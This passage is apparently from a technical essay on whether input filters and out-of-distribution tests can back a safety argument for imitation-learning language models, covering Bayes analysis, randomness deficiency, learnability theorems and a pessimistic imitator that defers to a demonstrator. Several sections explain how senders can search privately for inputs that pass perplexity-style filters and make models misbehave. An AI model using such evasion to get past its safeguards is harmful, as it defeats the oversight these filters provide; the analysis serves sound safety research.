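| Likelihood ratio | Rejects (I) | Rejects (I) | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Rejects (I) |
| Surprisal minus compressed length | Rejects (I) | Unclear | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Rejects (I) |
| Binoculars | Rejects (I) | Unclear | Accepts (I) | Mostly rejects (M) | Mostly accepts (M) |
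| Representation distance | Accepts (I) | Unclear | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Often rejects (M) |
| Ensemble disagreement | Accepts (I) | Unclear | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Rejects (I) |

A developer could require an input to pass all six scores. That would probably stop crude repetition and most unedited chatbot text, but also reject rare human writing more often. Recombined human text would still pass, if the inferences in its column are right.

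## Whether any computable test could support the safety argument

All six scores probably accept recombined text, so a developer might look for a seventh. To support the repaired argument, a test would have to meet three requirements:

1. Safety: it accepts almost no input on which the imitator leaves the human behavioural bound.
2. Usefulness: it accepts a large share of ordinary human text.
3. Robustness: it stays safe when people or programs choose inputs because they pass.

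The safety requirement concerns how the imitator behaves on an input, whether or not that input belongs to P. A test may therefore accept a chatbot's thank-you email, but it must reject a human text on which this imitator fails. Some detectors are both fairly safe and fairly useful on published benchmarks, but nobody chose the benchmark inputs to get past a detector.

### What passing a test is worth

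Bayes' rule gives the odds that an accepted input is non-human:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of non-human inputs / pass rate of human inputs)

Suppose one input in 100 is non-human, and the filter passes 99 per cent of human text and 1 per cent of unselected non-human text. Selected non-human text passes as often as human text.

| Non-human inputs that someone selected | Pass rate of all non-human inputs | Non-human share of accepted inputs |
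|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| One in ten | 10.8% | 0.11% |
| All | 99% | 1% |

In the last row the two pass rates are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. One input in 100 is non-human both before filtering and among the inputs that pass. Passing is therefore no evidence that an input is human, however well the filter did in the first row.

Testing a filter on a fixed collection of non-human texts estimates how often it accepts texts that weren't chosen to pass it. A sender who can run the filter privately can discard whatever fails and send only what passes. If the filter wrongly accepts one non-human text in a million, the sender needs about a million tries to find one, and can then send it as often as they like. Researchers have found fluent inputs that pass perplexity filters and still make language models misbehave. A better filter makes the search longer, which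 may be enough to stop a sender with little time or computing power.

### Randomness deficiency

Each practical score detects a few kinds of pattern, and a sender can use some other kind. In 1966 the logician Per Martin-Löf showed how to combine every computable test into one. A test in his sense gives each text a number, and false alarms are limited because a text drawn from P scores m or more with probability at most 2 to the power −m. His universal test scores every text at least as high as any other test does, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the text.

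A quantity called randomness deficiency does the same job with an explicit formula:

d(x|P) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P)

K(x|P) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x when it can look up probabilities under P. The other term, the surprisal of x in bits, is about the length x would have in the best code for draws from P. A large deficiency means that K(x|P) is much smaller than the surprisal, so x contains a pattern that P doesn't account for.

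In 1,000 tosses of the biased coin, a sequence of 900 heads followed by 100 tails has a surprisal of 469 bits, exactly the average, so the typicality test accepts it. A program of perhaps 40 bits can print it, which makes the deficiency about 430 bits. The deficiency is also large for the repeated sentence that a filter wrongly accepted even when the scorer was P itself. Its fifty copies had a surprisal of 497 nats, or 717 bits. A program could store the first copy in about 115 bits and use another 30 to repeat it, so the deficiency is at least about 570 bits.

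The false-alarm rate follows in one line. The average of 2 to the power d over texts drawn from P is

Σ P(x) 2^d(x|P) = Σ 2^−K(x|P) ≤ 1

The last step holds if no complete program is the beginning of another, which is how K is usually defined. If the average is at most 1, texts with a deficiency of m or more have a total probability of at most 2^(−m). A cutoff of 10 bits therefore rejects at most one human text in 1,024, which easily meets the usefulness requirement.

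No program can compute K. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all texts in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. That short program would then describe the text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

A developer can still approximate K from above by running all possible programs for longer and longer and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate of K can only fall, so the estimate of the deficiency can only rise, and in general nobody can tell when it has stopped rising. The developer may therefore find out that a text is atypical but never gets confirmation that it is typical, which a filter needs before accepting it. The score of Serrà and colleagues, surprisal minus compressed length, is a computable version of the same formula, with a file compressor in place of K and the model in place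 of P.

The formula also needs P. If the developer substitutes Q, the same inequality shows that Q's own samples nearly always have a low deficiency, so the test accepts them however unlike human writing they are. The deficiency of recombined text also depends on P. If joining the recipe to the court judgment adds only 10 nats (14 bits) to the negative log-probability under P, the instruction "join these two texts" is about as long as that increase, and the deficiency stays near zero. If people make such joins so rarely that the increase is 100 nats, the deficiency is over 100 bits. The ideal test could then catch text that all six practical scores accept, but only because P tells it how rarely people make such joins.

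Even with P and unlimited computing power, deficiency would not quite measure safety. Suppose a program samples a text of 10,000 tokens from P, using a cryptographic generator with a 128-bit key for its random choices. The text has a surprisal of about 36,000 bits, but the program and its key might take only 5,000 bits to describe, so the deficiency is over 30,000 bits. Yet if the generator is secure, no feasible computation can distinguish such texts from ordinary samples from P. The imitator is itself a feasible computation, so it would behave much as it does on human writing. The ideal test would reject these texts anyway, and it would accept a typical human text on which this imitator happens to fail.

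### Sources that no test can detect

Someone who knew P exactly would still not know which distribution the other inputs come from. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat detection as a test on a single input, which came either from P or from some other distribution R. The test compares a score with a threshold, and the score can be any function of the input, including one that uses exact knowledge of P. They prove that for any such score, some R different from P produces the same distribution of scores as P does. At every threshold, the test then rejects inputs from R exactly as often as inputs from P, which is no better than chance. The proof assumes only that enough inputs share a score for R to divide probability among them differently than P does.

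In their illustration, P is a bell curve in two dimensions. They flip the sign of one coordinate for every point in two of the four quadrants, which leaves half of the plane empty. Each point stays at the same distance from the centre, so its density under P doesn't change. A likelihood test therefore doesn't detect the flip, and neither does the typicality test, because it is calculated from the same densities.

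Suppose people write a million different letters equally often, and the imitator behaves well on all but one of them. If R always produces that one letter, each input has the same probability under P as any other human letter, so a likelihood filter accepts it and the imitator fails on every request.

In the same example, failing to detect R would do no harm if the imitator behaved well on all the letters, so the proof alone doesn't show that the failure is dangerous. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that doesn't specify R. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to specify which foreign distributions they care about, not that detection is hopeless. When a developer knows R, the best possible test is to compare an input's probabilities under P and R.

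They also prove that if R sometimes produces inputs that P can produce too, every test makes some errors. They think image collections such as animals and house numbers don't overlap, and that models give house numbers a high likelihood because the models are inaccurate. In that case a perfect model would solve the problem by giving every image from outside its collection a probability of zero. The lack of overlap is plausible for photographs but much less so for text, because a person can type any string.

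When the two distributions overlap, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. Zhang and colleagues used a trained Glow model as P, so they had its exact densities, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The copy predicted new samples less well than the original, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but was slightly better at detecting photographs of celebrities, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. The difference is small and comes from one pair of distributions, but it shows that a developer can't count on a more accurate imitator to improve the filter.

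Their objection to typicality is simpler. For a source that produces ones 75 per cent of the time, replacing one sequence in the typical set with the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore can't justify rejecting the all-ones sequence.

### What a detector can learn from human text alone

A corpus of human text contains no examples labelled as foreign, so a detector trained on it must learn from familiar data alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when this is possible. They call detection learnable if, as the training data grows, some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that any rule in its class achieves, at the same rate for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration.

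If familiar and foreign inputs can come from any pair of distributions, detection isn't learnable for any class of rules worth considering, because the two kinds of input may overlap. Even without overlap, detection isn't learnable if the class has a finite VC dimension and there is no limit on how many inputs its rules can accept. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible, and neural networks usually have one. It isn't enough here because the training data contain no inputs that the algorithm should reject. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so the obstacle doesn't come from the choice of a threshold.

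Fang and colleagues also show that when only finitely many familiar distributions are possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each one, a single rule does nearly as well as possible against all the foreign distributions that might accompany it. An input filter would therefore need one rule that suits every possible sender. They advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere and recommend different algorithms for different situations.

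Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove the 2022 paper's conjecture that a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability if some rule in the class makes no errors. In their counterexample, each rule rejects a single number from 0 to 1 and accepts all the others, and the VC dimension is only 1. Infinitely many candidates for the rejected number remain no matter how many in-distribution numbers the algorithm sees.

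They then relax the definition to let the number of examples needed vary between distributions. Even then, a lack of overlap isn't enough. If a share α of the inputs is foreign, no learner has a guaranteed expected error below α(1 − α) for all pairs of distributions that don't overlap. When α is 1 per cent, the guaranteed error can't be lower than 0.99 per cent, which is barely better than the 1 per cent error from accepting every input.

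With stronger assumptions, Garov and Chaudhuri do obtain learners that work:

| What the developer may assume | What the learner accepts | Is there a fixed sample size that always suffices? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inputs lie more than a known distance from all familiar ones | Anything within that distance of a training example | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Inputs close to examples, or where the estimated familiar density is high | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum width |
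| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex and has a density | Anything that lies between training examples | No |

Text doesn't fit these assumptions well. "Give the patient 5 mg" and "Give the patient 500 mg" are close in wording, but an imitator might handle one well and the other badly. Distances between a network's internal vectors may separate the two, but nobody has shown that they separate all the inputs that matter. Convexity would mean that everything between two human texts is also human, so a test that assumes it could wrongly accept recombined text.

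The test could also require a discouragingly large number of examples. Covering a region ten times as wide as the acceptance distance can take 10ⁿ examples in n dimensions, and language models use vectors with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Real texts probably occupy a much thinner part of that space, so the number needed may be far smaller.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, and because the test samples are average cases. That seems right, but it doesn't help with inputs that someone selected.

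The general procedure is more cautious than any of the practical scores. It lists every pair of distributions that could have produced the training data, and accepts an input only if none of the foreign distributions in those pairs could produce it. As long as the true pair is on the list, the procedure never accepts a foreign input. But if the list is long enough to plausibly include the true pair, the procedure may reject nearly everything.

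### Short texts, known senders and narrow tasks

A defender of the safety argument can fairly object that these theorems concern infinitely many inputs or arbitrary senders, and that no real system has to handle either.

On any finite set of inputs, every test is computable in principle, because a program can contain a table of the right answers. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable on a finite set if familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap, provided that the class of rules available to the learner contains practically every way of accepting some inputs and rejecting others. There are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so specifying one such rule takes about 10⁴⁷⁰ bits. The learner can do little more than store the texts it has seen, and most human texts of that length never recur.

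Limiting the length makes K possible to compute in principle, but not in practice. A 100-token text with an average surprisal of 3.6 bits per token might need a program of up to 360 bits, and there are about 10¹⁰⁸ programs of that length to try.

The defender is still partly right, because the ideal test is stricter than safety requires. The cryptographic example suggests that a pattern no feasible computation can find will rarely affect the imitator. Uncomputability is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Even if K were easy to calculate, we would still not have P or know how senders choose their inputs.

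Limits on the senders help more. If a hospital's system takes messages only from its own staff, the developer doesn't need a guarantee against every R. The developer can estimate the failure rate reasonably well by testing the imitator on real messages, and the estimate holds as long as the staff keep writing in the same way. The system can also limit the number of attempts. If the filter wrongly accepts one non-human text in a million, a sender who gets 1,000 tries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one through. Limiting attempts works only if the sender can't practise on a copy of the filter or a similar model.

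A filter works best when the task is so narrow that the developer can list every input. For example, a clinic's booking form that offers 20 departments, 50 reasons for a visit and 365 dates has 365,000 possible inputs. Running the imitator 3,000 times on each takes about 1.1 billion runs. If an input produces no failures in its 3,000 runs, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. An attacker can choose only from the same list, so they gain very little by selecting inputs. Such a filter meets all three requirements to a known degree, and it doesn't use perplexity or P. However, it prevents users from entering free text, which removes most of what makes a language model useful.

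### Verified human origin

A developer could check where inputs came from instead of judging their content. Senders might have to attach a digital signature that identifies them, or type on a device that records the keystrokes and certifies the record. This is an advantage over every score in the previous section, because a program can't pass such a check by searching for the right words.

But a signature shows only that the holder of a key sent the text, and a keystroke record shows only that someone typed it. A person can copy out a string that a program found, and one person willing to do this is enough to get such a string past the test. In the Bayes calculation, the pass rate of machine-made inputs then depends on how many people are willing to do it.

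Knowing that a human wrote the input isn't enough to support the safety argument, because the people who wrote the training data were not trying to make an imitator fail. Someone who writes the worst message they can think of may produce text that the data hardly cover. Training guarantees only average performance, which gives almost no protection against such a sender.

The check also makes language models less useful. People ask them to summarise web pages, read the output of other programs and answer emails that a chatbot may have drafted. Much of this text has no verifiable author, although an imitator could handle a lot of it safely.

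Verifying an input's origin is more useful for slowing people down and holding them responsible. Someone typing one input a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than five years to complete a search that takes a million attempts. If that person can search on a copy of the imitator and type only the result, the delay disappears, but the developer still knows who typed it.

### An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

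A different approach is to accept every input and change the imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that acts alone only as far as all its plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise hands the decision to the demonstrator. It works as follows:

1. Start with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a positive prior weight.
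2. Update the weights by Bayes' rule on the actions that the demonstrator actually took.
3. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
5. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

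A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. In this invented example, three models remain, and the imitator has to respond to two messages.

| Message | Source of the probabilities | Thank the sender | Ask a question | Say nothing | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Model A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Familiar | Model B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
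| Familiar | Model C | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | – |
| Familiar | Imitator | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar | Model A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Unfamiliar | Model B | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | – |
| Unfamiliar | Model C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | – |
| Unfamiliar | Imitator | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weighted the three models equally would average their predictions. On the unfamiliar message it would take each action about a third of the time, although two of those actions are rare if model A is correct. The pessimistic imitator queries the demonstrator instead, because its models disagree about what the demonstrator would do next. It can detect that disagreement without establishing whether the message came from P.

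The main guarantee holds as long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the models that the imitator keeps. The probability that it stays there for the imitator's whole lifetime is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. While it stays, the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to an action can't be higher than the true probability, so the imitator will never take an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. This human behavioural bound applies to any input, including one that an attacker selected.

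The limit is looser for actions the demonstrator takes only rarely. If the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ at some step, the overall probability of an action is at most 1 + θ times what it would be with the demonstrator in charge. For example, if θ is 1/2, an action the demonstrator would take with probability 1 in 1,000 has an overall probability of at most 1.5 in 1,000.

Over many steps these factors multiply, so Cohen and colleagues also need the imitator to ask less and less often. They prove that

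expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ s, where s = A α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

and A is the number of available actions. Because the sum is finite, nobody can make the imitator keep asking at a constant rate forever, whatever inputs they send. The proof puts no restriction on the environment.

From this they derive a limit on the probability of any bad event within t steps. If the event has a very small probability p when the demonstrator acts throughout, the limit is roughly

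t² s / (ln(1/p))³

The limit approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Even in a generous case, with two actions, a prior weight of one half on the truth, an α of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives a value below 1 only if p is less than about 10 to the power −214,000. The limit guarantees nothing for any realistic event. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

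The imitator does much better than this in their simulation. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator chooses among about half a million models of the agent, with α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, on roughly 4 per cent of the clients' requests, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the proved value of s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so this result does not follow from the theorem. The test was also easy, because the true agent was among the models.

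The argument assumes an exact computational model of the demonstrator, which is the hardest assumption to meet outside a simulation. Cohen and colleagues concede that a computational model of a real demonstrator will always be somewhat wrong, and they leave approximate models to later research. They also offer no general way to set α. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which the developer has to guess. The long-run limit also assumes that the environment responds the same way regardless of who chose the action. An attacker who could see which replies came from the person and adapted to them would break this assumption.

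For a language model, it isn't obvious whom the imitator should ask. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the text in a web corpus, and they aren't available to answer questions. A member of staff could stand in for them, but the imitator would then be learning from someone else. People can also type almost anything. If the true demonstrator gives every string some small probability, a guarantee that the imitator never does what the demonstrator would never do excludes very little, and safety depends on the weaker limits on rare actions.

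In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as a remedy for the failure they found in KL penalties. The pessimistic imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's as long as the true model is on its list, so an agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. But if the plausible models disagree completely, the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, and the agent can only ask for help.

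Nobody yet has a practical way to build the imitator. Restricting its list to programs that run in linear time makes it computable, but it would still have to keep weights for a vast number of programs. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal on a language model, and they describe a workable approximation as an open question. They think a small ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless the developer has a strong argument that the ensemble includes every relevant explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour.
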